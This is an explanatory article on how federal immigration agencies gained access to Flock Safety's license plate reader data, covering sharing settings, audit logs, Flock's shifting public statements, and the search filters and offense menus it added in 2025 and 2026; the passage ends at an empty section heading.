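# How Flock Safety responded to reports that immigration agencies used its license plate data

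## How police search Flock's cameras, and how immigration agencies can reach the data

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells automated license plate readers (ALPRs), roadside cameras that photograph each passing vehicle and turn the picture into a searchable record. Malls, hardware chains, schools and neighborhood associations buy the cameras, but most of the argument about Flock concerns police departments. Flock also runs the software police use to search one another's cameras. In 2025 reporters and researchers found that agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs federal immigration enforcement, had accessed plate data from towns that had not knowingly shared it with them. Flock responded with denials, then an admission, then more than a year of product changes. How much those changes matter depends on how a search works and how many ways federal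 agents can get data from a town's cameras.

### What a camera records, and who owns it

Under Flock Safety's license plate policy, a record consists of images of the plate and the vehicle, the plate number and state, vehicle characteristics such as color and make, and the date, time and camera location. Officers can search without a plate number by describing the vehicle, including details such as a roof rack or a broken window, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR). The record does not include the driver's name, but police can get the registered owner's name from a state licensing database and link the vehicle's movements to that person.

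By default, Flock deleted records after 30 days, but customers could choose another period. In August 2026, the company announced a new default of seven days, with longer storage for evidence tied to a case number, according to Rankin and Lauer's (2026) Associated Press report, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. These limits apply only to records in Flock's system. Each department decides how long to keep the results of its searches.

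The July version of Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) left ownership of the data ("all right, title and interest") with the customer. It also let Flock disclose footage to law enforcement, government officials or third parties if the law required it, or if Flock had a "good faith belief" that disclosure was reasonably necessary for purposes such as complying with legal process or handling an emergency. Hillsborough, North Carolina, ended its relationship with Flock over that wording, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), an NPR story.

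Flock rewrote its terms in 2026. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) read the February version as leaving formal ownership of the data with the customer while giving Flock exclusive control over the form in which customers see it, plus a perpetual license to use it to improve Flock's services. In August, Flock's chief legal officer announced another version in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026). It classes customer data as the customer's confidential information and drops a clause that had let Flock disclose such information at a government agency's request to address a risk of imminent harm. Flock's online terms, including the August version, don't change contracts that cities negotiated separately, so what Flock may do with a city's data depends on which text that city signed. The immigration dispute, however, is mostly about sharing settings and user accounts rather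 than data ownership.

Flock told reporters in the summer of 2026 that it operated more than 120,000 cameras, and that figure is probably about right. Mazurov (2026), in *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline*, described a researcher's map with more than 170,000 cameras and 130,000 other devices, built from a December 2025 snapshot of Flock's own records. But some of those cameras were only planned or already decommissioned. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) counted only cameras listed as in service and got 123,638, which is close to Flock's figure, allowing for the months between the snapshot and the company's statement. DeFlock The USA's count is more credible because the group campaigns against the cameras and had reason to prefer the larger number. Flock estimated that its customers included some 5,000 law enforcement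 agencies and 6,000 communities (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

### Three kinds of sharing

Each customer's cameras form a "network" with its own administrator, who decides which other agencies, if any, can search it. Under one-to-one sharing, one agency gives access to one other named agency. Statewide lookup opens the cameras to participating agencies in the same state, and National Lookup opens them to participating agencies across the country. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by its chief executive, Garrett Langley, described National Lookup as a tool for investigating far-reaching crimes such as trafficking and for finding missing persons, and said it accepts only complete plate numbers.

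National Lookup matters most here because of its scale. According to the ACLU, Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its law enforcement customers had enrolled. The tool also lets police search far more networks than they could through one-to-one sharing. UWCHR found 91 organizations listed as sharing data one-to-one with the police department of Renton, Washington, while the department's own log recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks.

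Enrolling takes one checkbox, so a department can open its cameras to police across the country without anyone making a deliberate decision. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted a practitioner's account of a police chief who said he had not known that his department had opted in. Many city officials told NPR something similar. Flock says each customer has sole authority over sharing, but customers often had that authority while their own officials did not know that sharing was on.

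### What the audit log contains

Flock's software records each search in an audit log. By UWCHR's description, an entry in 2025 had these fields:

- the user who ran the search and the organization that user belongs to
- the date of the search and the period it covered
- how many networks and how many devices it reached
- the plate number, whole or partial
- the reason the user gave
- an associated case number
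- any filters, such as vehicle make or state

The results are missing. A log can establish that somebody looked for a car, never whether they found it.

Customers get the log in two forms. An organization audit lists searches by an agency's own users, including the number of outside networks searched but not their names. A network audit lists searches that outsiders ran on the agency's cameras. To work out whose cameras a search covered, a researcher has to collect network audits from multiple departments and match the entries, which is roughly what UWCHR did in Washington state.

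Langley wrote in June 2025 that Flock permanently records every search in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras were included. This happens whichever kind of sharing the officer used, according to van Pelt's *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, an article on a site critical of Flock. A nationwide search is therefore recorded in thousands of audit trails, and any of those agencies may have to release its copy under a public records law. Much of what the public knows about immigration searches comes from records released this way. The logs now contain less detail. In January 2026 Flock told customers that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the free-text reason, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2026).

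### One search from Dallas

On March 6, 2025, Dallas police ran a search with "ICE+ERO" in the reason field. ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, and ERO is Enforcement and Removal Operations, the ICE branch that carries out deportations. The search reached 6,674 networks with 77,771 devices, according to NextShark's *ICE gained backdoor access to nationwide license plate camera network*, which summarized an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media.

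The search was so large that the officer probably used National Lookup, which requires a full plate number. The officer logged in with a Dallas account, entered the plate, typed a reason and ran the search. Flock's software then compared the plate with the stored records of every camera open to Dallas. Nobody at the 6,674 networks had to approve the search, because their administrators' settings already allowed it, and police typically run such searches without a warrant. The search seems to have covered most of the country's Flock cameras. Flock was advertising more than 80,000 cameras that fall, but the comparison is loose because "devices" may include things other than plate readers.

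One of the networks belonged to the police in Danville, Illinois. Anonymous researchers obtained Danville's log through a public records request and gave it to 404 Media. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 lookups from June 2024 to early May 2025 that police had run at the request of federal agencies, as informal favors to them, or with a possible immigration focus.

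Not all of the 4,000 lookups were attempts to deport someone. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said one search it had labeled "immigration" concerned a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. An officer in Glencoe, Illinois, described an informal request from federal agents about a criminal matter unrelated to immigration. The count can also miss immigration searches, which worries critics more. If an officer looks up a plate for ICE and enters "investigation" as the reason, a keyword count won't include that search.

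### The routes to local data

The names of the agencies matter because Flock's denials depend on them. DHS includes both ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent of the Border Patrol. ICE has two main operational branches, ERO and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), so a trial account for HSI is a trial account for part of ICE, whatever the trial's purpose. HSI has traditionally investigated crimes such as child exploitation and trafficking, but UWCHR cited reports that some 90% of its staff had moved to deportation work since January 2025. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) answers "No", and further down lists a pilot with HSI that ran from March 3 to May 1, 2025. The two statements are compatible because the question is in the present tense and the pilot had ended. A denial that ICE has a "contract" or "direct access" could also be accurate even if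 ICE gets data, because a pilot needs no contract and a local officer's search on ICE's behalf gives ICE no direct access.

UWCHR requested logs and sharing settings from 48 Washington law enforcement agencies and sorted what it found into front-door, back-door and side-door access.

A local agency can share its data directly with a federal agency that has its own Flock account, an arrangement called one-to-one sharing. At least eight Washington agencies, including the Yakima and Auburn police, appear to have shared with the Border Patrol this way in 2025. Flock still has federal customers, including national parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases. Since August 2025, it has limited all federal users to one-to-one sharing, which a local agency must allow.

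UWCHR uses "back door" to mean access that the cameras' owner had not explicitly authorized. Border Patrol searches appeared in the logs of at least ten Washington police departments that had not listed the Border Patrol as a partner. The Border Patrol searched Renton's and Prosser's data even though neither department had any federal or out-of-state agency on its sharing list. The searches ran from at least May 9 to August 24, 2025, the same dates Flock later gave for its CBP pilot.

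It is less clear how the Border Patrol gained access. 404 Media concluded that CBP had in effect received the whole national network. A more mundane possibility is that local administrators had left National Lookup on, which would have let in the federal account along with all the others. UWCHR's records did not show who had enabled the setting. Flock rejects the phrase "back door" and insists that customers decide who can search their data. That defense holds only if the departments had enrolled in National Lookup, and even then only formally, because a department can hardly be said to have chosen a federal partner it did not know was there. In August 2025, Flock announced in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that it would keep federal users out of statewide and nationwide lookup from then on.

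That change does not stop "side door" searches, which a local officer runs for a federal colleague. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches with the reason "ICE" across 89 networks, and UWCHR found matching entries in the logs of at least ten other agencies. UWCHR also cited a blog's report that HSI agents and others had written to police mailing lists in June 2025 asking for Flock searches, and that officers from several departments ran them. ICE needs no account for this, and a city that has never dealt with ICE is exposed through every agency it shares with. Leaving a lookup setting on is therefore still a risk, even with federal accounts removed from the lookup. Sharing only within Washington seems to have helped Olympia and Mount Vernon, whose logs showed no Border Patrol or immigration-related searches from January to July 2025. But Lynnwood's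 sharing list had no out-of-state agencies either, and its log did contain immigration-related searches. Flock's later search filters and offense menus are aimed at searches run for federal colleagues.

A federal employee might also use a local login. Flock's 2025 terms forbade users to share passwords, and there is little evidence that this happens. The closest case is from Richmond, Virginia, where an analyst with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives improperly used the city's Flock system to help an immigration investigation, according to *Reported*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of news accounts. Richmond police then blocked federal access and said that the employee who had allowed it no longer worked there. The timeline doesn't make clear whether the analyst had a password from the city or borrowed one, in which case the log would have shown the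 wrong person's name.

The last route is through hotlists, which are lists of wanted plates. Flock's software checks every new camera read against them and alerts police to a match. Contract text from Flock Safety in the council papers of Los Gatos, California, describes hotlists as including data from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's shared database, along with missing-person alerts and plates that local police enter by hand. If a federal agency can get a plate onto such a list, the software will check local camera reads for it from then on. Because this doesn't require a search, a log of searches would not show the resulting alerts.

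### Why this is a legal matter for cities

In some states, a city that shares plate data too widely may be breaking the law. California forbids its police to share the data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Virginia allows plate readers only for certain investigations and has limited sharing since July 2025. Illinois requires outside agencies to declare in writing that they will not use its data to enforce other states' abortion or immigration laws. Washington had no plate reader law as of October 2025, but its Keep Washington Working Act bars local police from using resources for civil immigration enforcement, and UWCHR judged that the Yakima County searches almost certainly violated that act.

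## The first denials and the admission of federal pilots, May to October 2025

404 Media's report of May 27, 2025, on the Danville log described local officers running searches on behalf of federal agents. 404 Media then believed that ICE had no access of its own, and Flock did not correct it. Flock told 404 Media that customers own all their data and choose whom to share it with, that sharing requires both agencies to opt in, and that it keeps usage records indefinitely so that police commanders and city leaders can check them. Its reply did not mention federal accounts. According to dates Flock later published, a pilot for HSI, a part of ICE, had ended 26 days before the report, and a pilot for CBP had been running for 18 days.

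The point about records was fair, but a log protects a city only if someone reads it. Danville's mayor told 404 Media that "what is being alleged is not happening," although his police department's log listed the searches. When UWCHR asked Washington cities for their logs that summer, Sedro-Woolley said it had never run either kind of audit report. Five other cities refused to release their network audits, arguing that the reports were not public records because the cities had not reviewed them.

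On June 19, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, published a longer answer on the company's website. He rejected the phrase "back door" and called cooperation with federal agents "a local decision". One of his examples was a child trafficking case in which police in Taylor, Michigan, had worked with HSI. He did not mention that HSI had run its own trial of Flock that spring, or that CBP and the Nashville office of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) were both running trials on the day he wrote.

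Another denial in that statement also proved wrong. Relying on the sheriff, Langley wrote that a Texas woman whom deputies had looked for after an abortion "was never under criminal investigation". Public records later showed that deputies had been investigating the death of the fetus and had discussed whether they could charge her, according to Dodds in *Inside the AI police tech firm whose data is being fed to*, an article in The Independent.

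On August 6, two House Democrats, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), gave Flock two weeks to hand over any contracts with ICE and a list of National Lookup searches that mentioned ICE, CBP or abortion. The request for contracts did not cover trials conducted without one. The request for searches was better because it asked which agency had run each search.

### Loveland and the one-to-one explanation

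The Denver television station 9NEWS found the federal account that month through a public records request. It reported in *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol* that police in Loveland, a city north of Denver, had given the Border Patrol access to their cameras. Flock told the station that the Border Patrol was not a customer and was not on the nationwide network, and that ICE, the Border Patrol and CBP had no direct access. The company said Loveland had a one-to-one arrangement with the Border Patrol and that Flock was still looking into how it had started. This explanation doesn't hold together very well, because an agency that can search Loveland's cameras through one-to-one sharing has direct access to them.

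Flock then changed its account. It told 9NEWS that CBP had access through a pilot program and could ask any local agency to share data, according to *Flock admits federal immigration agents have direct access to tracking data* (2025), the campaign site Ban the Cams' summary of the station's second report. A local police chief whom Flock had assured that no federal agency had access then learned of CBP's access. Flock still made the access sound limited by saying that CBP had sent requests and some departments had agreed.

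On August 25, 404 Media published search data from three police departments. Its article *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that CBP had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, about as many as Flock then advertised in total. One of the departments said it had not known or understood that it was sharing with CBP.

One-to-one sharing can't account for the Border Patrol's searches of data from Boulder, Colorado. Boulder Reporting Lab (2025) found more than 100 Border Patrol searches that included the city's data before Boulder left National Lookup in June. Yet the police department had no agreement with the Border Patrol for Flock searches, according to City of Boulder's *Flock Safety* page. National Lookup can account for the searches, and Senator Wyden (2025) later wrote that CBP's access had included that tool. So Flock's first answer to 9NEWS,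 that the Border Patrol was not on the nationwide network, was wrong.

The Associated Press reported a much lower figure. It found that the Border Patrol temporarily had access through Flock to at least 1,600 plate readers in 22 states, according to the Wednesday Journal, a newspaper in Oak Park, Illinois. That count may include only cameras whose owners had shared them directly. 404 Media's figure is a better measure of the reach of an actual CBP search because it comes from the search logs.

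### The Illinois audit

On the same Monday, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that CBP had gained access to Illinois data, according to an audit by his office. The office had started auditing Flock after the Texas abortion search, which had covered Illinois cameras, and had sampled 12 local police agencies. It said in Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025) that Flock lacked "proper safeguards" and that the company's leadership had been unaware of the CBP pilot. Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut off CBP's access.

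Whether Flock broke the law is less clear than that announcement suggested. The 2023 Illinois law bars sharing plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws and sets no specific penalties, according to *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025). Flock disputed that it had broken the law. ABC News' *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* noted that Giannoulias did not say CBP had sought immigration information, and a Flock representative told the Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking.

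That is possible. In the Washington logs, UWCHR found that some Border Patrol users gave "narcotics trafficking" or "money laundering" as their reason for searching. Others wrote "immigration", and some wrote only "USBP" or "targeting", which doesn't reveal the purpose of the search. The published evidence therefore supports the finding about safeguards better than the finding about purpose.

Giannoulias's office soon found that police in Forest Park, Illinois, had also shared data with CBP from a system made by a Flock competitor, Motorola Solutions, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. A city that replaced Flock with a competitor would still have to check the new system's sharing settings.

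### What Langley admitted on August 25

In a statement on Flock Safety's website that same day, Langley admitted that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". He wrote that Flock had no contract with any DHS agency but had run "limited pilots" with CBP and HSI to help them fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. It had paused all ongoing federal pilots the week before.

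He blamed the trouble on poor communication ("We clearly communicated poorly") and on Flock's failure to create "distinct permissions and protocols" for federal users. Without them, the software handled a federal agency much like a police department, so a CBP user could search through the same nationwide tool.

Flock said that CBP had no direct access when CBP had an account. The statement was false, so "communicated poorly" is too kind a description of this first failure. It is less clear whether anyone at Flock knew it was false. Giannoulias's office accepted that the leadership had not known about the pilot, and Langley wrote that the company had gone through its audit logs to get "a full picture". In a company of about 1,500 people, the people answering reporters could plausibly not have known about a sales trial. But Flock had been telling cities to rely on those same logs, and CBP's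 searches had been in them since May.

Langley gave no dates for the pilots and no count of searches. He did not say which statements had been wrong or which customers' cameras CBP had searched. He also left out the trials with ATF and the Navy's investigators, because he wrote only about DHS.

He promised the following:

- a separate "Federal" user category, with clear labels in sharing requests and audits
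- no federal users in statewide or nationwide lookup
- more training for customers on sharing settings and their local laws
- a public list of new compliance tools, with regular updates
- corrections to the public record

A sharing report dated July 29 from the police in Arlington, Washington, already listed "US Border Patrol [Federal]" among the agencies with access, so the new permissions mattered more than the new label. Langley promised corrections where Flock had given "incomplete" information, though he had called the information "inaccurate" at the start of the same statement.

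### The full list of pilots

Flock published the dates in January 2026, on the page where it denies sharing data with ICE. Flock Safety describes a pilot as a trial that it used to offer prospective customers before a contract, and it calls this list complete:

| Agency | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | July 21, 2021 | July 14, 2023 |
| National Park Service (Tennessee) | September 17, 2021 | December 4, 2024 |
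| ATF, Louisville | August 23, 2022 | May 19, 2025 |
| ATF, Nashville | February 2023 | June 23, 2025 |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) | January 2, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| HSI | March 3, 2025 | May 1, 2025 |
| CBP | May 9, 2025 | August 24, 2025 |

Four of these trials lasted about two years or more, which is a long time to test a product. Flock had been giving federal agencies trial access since 2021, which makes it harder to see the CBP pilot as one employee's mistake. The DHS trials were much shorter, at about two months for HSI and three and a half for CBP.

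The table shows why Flock's wording mattered. The company had earlier insisted that it had no federal contracts, according to Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025), and every pilot in the table is compatible with that denial. Its August denial of "direct access" was true of ICE by then, at least by Flock's own accounts, because the HSI trial had ended in May. It was false for CBP, whose trial ran until August 24.

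On the later page, Flock says it announced in August 2025 that it would no longer conduct federal pilots, but Langley's statement that month described them as "paused", and he introduced the new controls as a way to work with federal agencies. The page also omits the Secret Service, although Wyden wrote that Flock officials had confirmed to his office that the agency had access as part of a pilot in 2025. Either the list is incomplete or somebody gave Wyden's staff the wrong information.

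### What the August change closed and what it left open

In August, Flock moved federal agencies into a separate type of account with fewer tools and removed them from the statewide and national lookups. A federal agency can now search a town's cameras from its own account only if that town has agreed to one-to-one sharing with it. Flock also stopped federal agencies from finding California agencies in the system or sending them sharing requests, as it had for Virginia agencies in July.

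The change was an improvement for departments like Renton's, which had never agreed to share data with the Border Patrol, because it ended the method by which CBP had gained access to nearly the whole network. Local agencies could still choose to share with federal ones, and Flock never said the change would prevent that.

The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras, objected three days after Langley's statement. Its attorney Michael Soyfer argued that the change would do "very little", because federal agents could still ask local users to run searches for them or share their logins. He wanted strict limits on how much data police can collect, and a warrant requirement.

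Denver's records support this objection. The police department and the mayor's office held back the city's audit logs for more than three months, according to the ACLU of Colorado's *Flock ICE Statement* (2025), and city council members received redacted copies on July 23, 2025. The first search for ICE in those logs dates from June 13, 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. In a fact check for The Colorado Sun, Tingley (2026) reported that police around the country made nearly 1,400 ICE- or immigration-related searches of Denver's data in 2024 and 2025.

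Those were searches by police departments, so the new rule for federal accounts would have stopped few of them, if any. What helped Denver was leaving National Lookup, which it did on April 8, 2025, a month before the CBP pilot began. (The 1,400 shouldn't be added to 404 Media's 4,000, because the two counts probably include many of the same nationwide searches.)

Denver kept sharing its license plate data with other Colorado departments, which left the data exposed to borrowed logins. Loveland's police had let a federal agent use their Flock account, and the agent ran 26 ICE-related searches between April 3 and April 25, 2025. Boulder Reporting Lab identified the agent's agency as ATF. The Loveland case is clearer than the one in Richmond, and Wyden wrote that local police had shared passwords with federal agents in several cases. Flock made password sharing easier by not requiring a second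 login step, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The company confirmed to Congress in October that it did not require this step, according to a letter Wyden sent to the Federal Trade Commission the next month.

Denver revoked Loveland's access to its data after the 9NEWS report. According to CBS News' *Denver extends contract for Flock cameras with new safeguards*, the city later closed its data to all outside agencies and extended its Flock contract for five months at no cost, with a $100,000 fine for any sharing with the federal government.

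Neither Denver nor Boulder wanted to lose the cameras' help with crime. Denver police called them instrumental in reducing auto theft. Boulder reported 34.5% fewer vehicle thefts since it began using plate readers in January 2022 than in the previous five-year average, though that comparison doesn't show how much of the drop the cameras caused. Boulder officials also gave a stronger, more specific example. They said Flock helped police quickly find the car of the suspect in the June 2025 Pearl Street Mall attack, and the car had more explosives in it.

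### What Flock told Congress, and what Wyden concluded

On July 25, Wyden announced that Flock would apply its search filters to Oregon's cameras. The filters block searches whose stated reason mentions immigration or abortion. Wyden's staff kept asking questions, and in September Flock officials confirmed that CBP, HSI, the Secret Service and NCIS all had access that year.

Flock also explained the false assurances. In a passage that Wyden quoted in his October 16 letter to Langley, the company blamed "internal miscommunication" and admitted that "customers were inaccurately informed that Flock did not have any relationship with DHS". Langley had written in August about inaccurate public statements. Flock now went further by conceding that it had misinformed the customers who were deciding whom to share data with. The assurance was false even without a signed agreement, because "relationship"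 is a broader word than "contract". Wyden used the word "deceived", but the evidence establishes only that customers got false information, not that Flock meant to mislead them.

Flock told Wyden's office that CBP had run about 200 searches during its pilot and HSI about 175. UWCHR found thousands of Border Patrol searches in Washington logs, but they don't by themselves contradict the CBP figure, because 200 searches, each recorded by all 17 agencies whose data the Border Patrol searched, would produce 3,400 entries. However, more than 100 Border Patrol searches had already included Boulder's data before it left National Lookup in June, and the searches in Washington didn't peak until July and August. The real CBP total was therefore probably well above 200, unless Flock was counting something other than log entries. It may still have been much smaller than the number of searches that local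 police ran for federal agents, which is another reason to take Soyfer's objection seriously.

In the October letter Wyden withdrew his support for the July arrangement and advised communities to remove the cameras. He wrote that abuses were "not only likely but inevitable" and that Flock was "unable and uninterested in preventing them". His argument was mostly about the reason field. The filters can only catch an officer who types a forbidden word, and Flock let officers type almost anything. In a set of 11.4 million searches obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, more than 14%, or roughly 1.6 million, gave just the word "investigation" with no case number, so nobody can check their purpose from the log. Flock also did not proactively audit its customers' searches. Its communications chief had told the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police".

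Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, replied the same day. He disagreed that abuse was inevitable and complained that critics were using the company's openness against it, according to KLCC's *Sen. Ron Wyden says he’s concerned Automatic License Plate readers are still* (2025). He also argued that "credibly alleged abuses" across 6,000 communities were statistically negligible.

Haley has a point about openness, since a vendor that kept poorer logs would have faced fewer embarrassing stories. His statistical argument is weak, though. Alleged abuses are counted only when officers write down incriminating reasons, and judging by the 14% figure, many searches would never be counted whatever their purpose. Wyden's conclusion is also incomplete. Some abuse is close to certain in any system with thousands of police departments, so its inevitability doesn't settle whether a city should give up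 its cameras. Wyden would also have had to weigh the harm against the crimes the cameras help solve, which he doesn't do in the letter.

Flock soon returned to its older wording. On October 22, it responded to UWCHR's study in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), saying that it never shares customer data "without their knowledge or permission". It complained that the researchers had not contacted it and pointed out that it had already removed federal agencies from the lookups. Customers who had switched on National Lookup had arguably given permission, but the claim about their knowledge is not defensible, because Flock had just admitted to Congress that it had told customers it had no relationship with DHS.

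## Search filters, offense menus and altered audit logs, June 2025 to February 2026

Removing federal accounts from the statewide and national lookups did not stop local officers from searching on ICE's behalf. Flock addressed those searches separately by changing what officers must enter before a search and what other departments can read in the log afterward. It made the first of these changes in June 2025, two months before it restricted the federal accounts.

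### The keyword filter

Flock built the filter after the Texas abortion search. The company first looked for agencies that had promised to follow Illinois law but then ran multiple searches of Illinois cameras for reasons the law forbids. By June 12, 47 such agencies had lost access to Illinois data, according to Flock Safety (2025). The company announced the same day that software would check searches from then on. If the stated reason for a search contains a term that suggests a forbidden purpose, the software excludes Illinois cameras from the search.

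Colorado also got the filter in June, and California got it in July. In August, Flock extended the immigration filter to New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, making it automatic in seven states. It also extended a similar filter for reproductive care to eleven states and Washington, D.C. Cities elsewhere had to wait for the immigration filter until November 2025, when Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) announced that any police customer could turn it on. In those cities, the filter stays off until an administrator turns it on. Shaker Heights, a suburb of Cleveland, only found out it was off after activists discovered hundreds of immigration searches in the city's logs.

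In July 2025, Flock also let administrators require a case number for each search and write their own menu of acceptable reasons. In Virginia, where a new state law had taken effect, Flock itself required the case number. It made this a general requirement only in August 2026. A case number is more useful than a typed reason because someone can compare it with a case file. But the file belongs to the department that ran the search, so a city whose cameras were searched has to ask that department for it.

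### One search under the filter

For example, a Texas officer trying to find a car for ICE in January 2026 would open National Lookup, enter the full plate, pick an offense from a menu and type "ICE" as the reason. Flock's software would match the entry to its list of terms, exclude every network that had the immigration filter on and search the rest.

The filter takes a city's cameras out of a search, but the search still runs on many others. In January 2026, Florida's wildlife police ran searches with reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", and each reached more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

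Flock has described the logging of prohibited searches inconsistently. In November 2025 it wrote that the platform "doesn't process, store, or log any prohibited queries". That can't be true of the whole search, because immigration searches kept appearing in the logs of cities without the filter. In January 2026 Flock made the narrower and more believable claim that a prohibited search leaves no record on the cameras that block it. By October 2026 it had dropped that statement and wrote only that blocked searches "do not query or return data".

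If the January wording is right, a city with the filter on can't tell from its own log who tried to search its cameras for ICE. The Texas department's log wouldn't help much, because it doesn't name the networks searched. The city would have to get a network audit from another city that had left the filter off, find the Texas search there, and infer that the search would otherwise have included its own cameras.

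An Illinois city also could not repeat the review that caught the 47 agencies. That review relied on the reasons officers entered when they searched Illinois cameras, and the filter keeps searches with such reasons out of Illinois logs. An officer can then try again with a different reason, and the Illinois log will show only the second, ordinary-looking search. According to van Pelt in *"Official Police Business Only" Now Covers City Planning*, Flock shows a warning that prompts users to choose another reason.

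Leaving blocked searches out of the log is defensible, since nobody searched the city's cameras. But Flock could list blocked attempts separately, so that a city could see which departments it might want to stop sharing with.

### Reasons that get through

The filter can check only what the officer types, as Wyden objected, and officers often typed "investigation". One Oregon police department entered it 111 times in September 2025, and entered "hehehe" 20 times, according to ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as It Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*. Have I Been Flocked, a site that publishes search logs, found a search for someone described as "'suspicious' per a karen" and counted hundreds of thousands of entries that consisted only of "inv", "sus" or "test".

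The Oregon entries show that the software accepted anything that wasn't on its list, and that nobody at the department stopped the practice for a month. The ACLU treats "hehehe" as a sign that officers had learned to get around the filter. That goes further than the evidence, because officers wrote vague reasons long before the filter existed. Houston police, for example, gave "INV" as the reason for a nationwide search in October 2024.

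The filter can also block searches unrelated to deportation. For example, the Missouri trafficking stop that police had labeled "immigration" would have triggered it.

I would expect the filter to work best on officers who have nothing to hide.

Florida's state policy favors immigration work, so police there have little reason to disguise it, and the wildlife police openly wrote "I.C.E." An officer in Illinois or Washington who runs a search on ICE's behalf may be breaking state law, and so has a strong reason to write something else.

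### The offense menu

In December 2025, Flock began requiring officers to choose an offense type before any search. According to *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025), the categories come from the FBI's crime reporting system, with additions Flock made after hearing from customers. Officers can pick more than one, and administrators can remove categories from the menu unless the law requires the full list. An officer who picks "Other" must also type a reason. Flock had previously required a typed reason, but made it optional for all other categories unless the department requires it.

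With the menu, officers can no longer enter only "hehehe" as the reason for a search, as they could in the free-text box. The menu also gives them a standard label for immigration work, which should make honestly labeled searches easier to block. But officers can still choose a false label. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, which voted in January 2026 to end its contract, told NPR in Michigan Public's story that she worried an officer running an immigration search could choose a more "palatable" option. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* made the same objection in response to Flock's August 2026 plan to let cities restrict outside searches by offense type.

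O'Hara is right that the menu can't detect a false choice, but it does change what an officer has to do to hide a search. Entering "investigation" for an ICE search is vague but true, while choosing "motor vehicle theft" is a lie, and a department can discipline an officer more easily for a lie. Someone would still have to compare the search with a case file to catch the lie.

Some of the options are odd for a list of offenses. Van Pelt noticed "City Planning/Traffic Analysis" in Flock's own screenshot of the menu.

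### What Cleveland's logs contain

Cleveland turned on the immigration filter on November 17, 2025. Its logs, the closest thing to a public test of the filter, show 163 searches between December 28 and January 27 with "immigration" as the stated reason, according to IRTF Cleveland's *Records show Cleveland’s Flock network used for immigration searches*, a repost of a cleveland.com report.

A city spokesman said in Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council postpones discussion on contract extension* (2026) that Flock had mistakenly attached a new drone program for the fire and ambulance services to the police network, so the searches appeared in the log although no data went out. That could well be true, and a corrected set of records no longer included those searches. But the city also said that the drones can't collect plate data, while Flock advertises drones that recognize plates in flight.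 City officials also took months to notice the entries, although they said they audited the logs regularly.

In late February 2026, the sheriff's office in Florence County, South Carolina, ran a dozen searches of Cleveland's network with the label "Drugs/Narcotics – ICE STORM", according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland may extend its Flock license plate reader contract*. A 2025 news story described an operation of that name as a series of traffic stops made with ICE. The filter should have caught the word "ICE", and a Flock spokesman could not immediately say why it hadn't. Flock may exempt drug searches because "ice" is also slang for methamphetamine, but that is a guess.

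Signal Cleveland analyzed nearly 8 million searches of the city's network from late December to mid-May and found that officers had chosen "Other" for about 1% of them. Of the older searches that Wyden cited, more than 14% gave just "investigation" and no case number. The two figures measure different things, because a search labeled "Drugs/Narcotics – investigation" no longer counts as vague, even if it had nothing to do with drugs. Cleveland's own officers chose "Other" about 9% of the time. In around a third of those cases they added only "invest", and 218 entries read "Other – other".

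Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the stated reasons for searches before and after the filter was introduced. Cleveland's totals can't show how those reasons changed. The Land's opinion piece *Cleveland built a better system for tracking immigrants than attracting them* reported nearly 2,000 searches in 2025 that used immigration or ICE terms, and the count for early 2026 is far lower. But a filter that keeps blocked searches out of the log will lower the count whether officers abandon those searches or reword their reasons.

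Logs from a city without the filter would be a better guide to the filter's effect. In Shaker Heights, outside agencies ran 196 immigration-related searches from December 20 to January 20, 45 from then to the end of March, and 41 in April, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Shaker Heights changes Flock camera policy*. Their share of all outside searches fell from about 49 per 100,000 to about 30. Officers may have become more guarded or run fewer such searches. The figures begin six months after the filter did, so they can't show what it changed.

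### Masked audit logs

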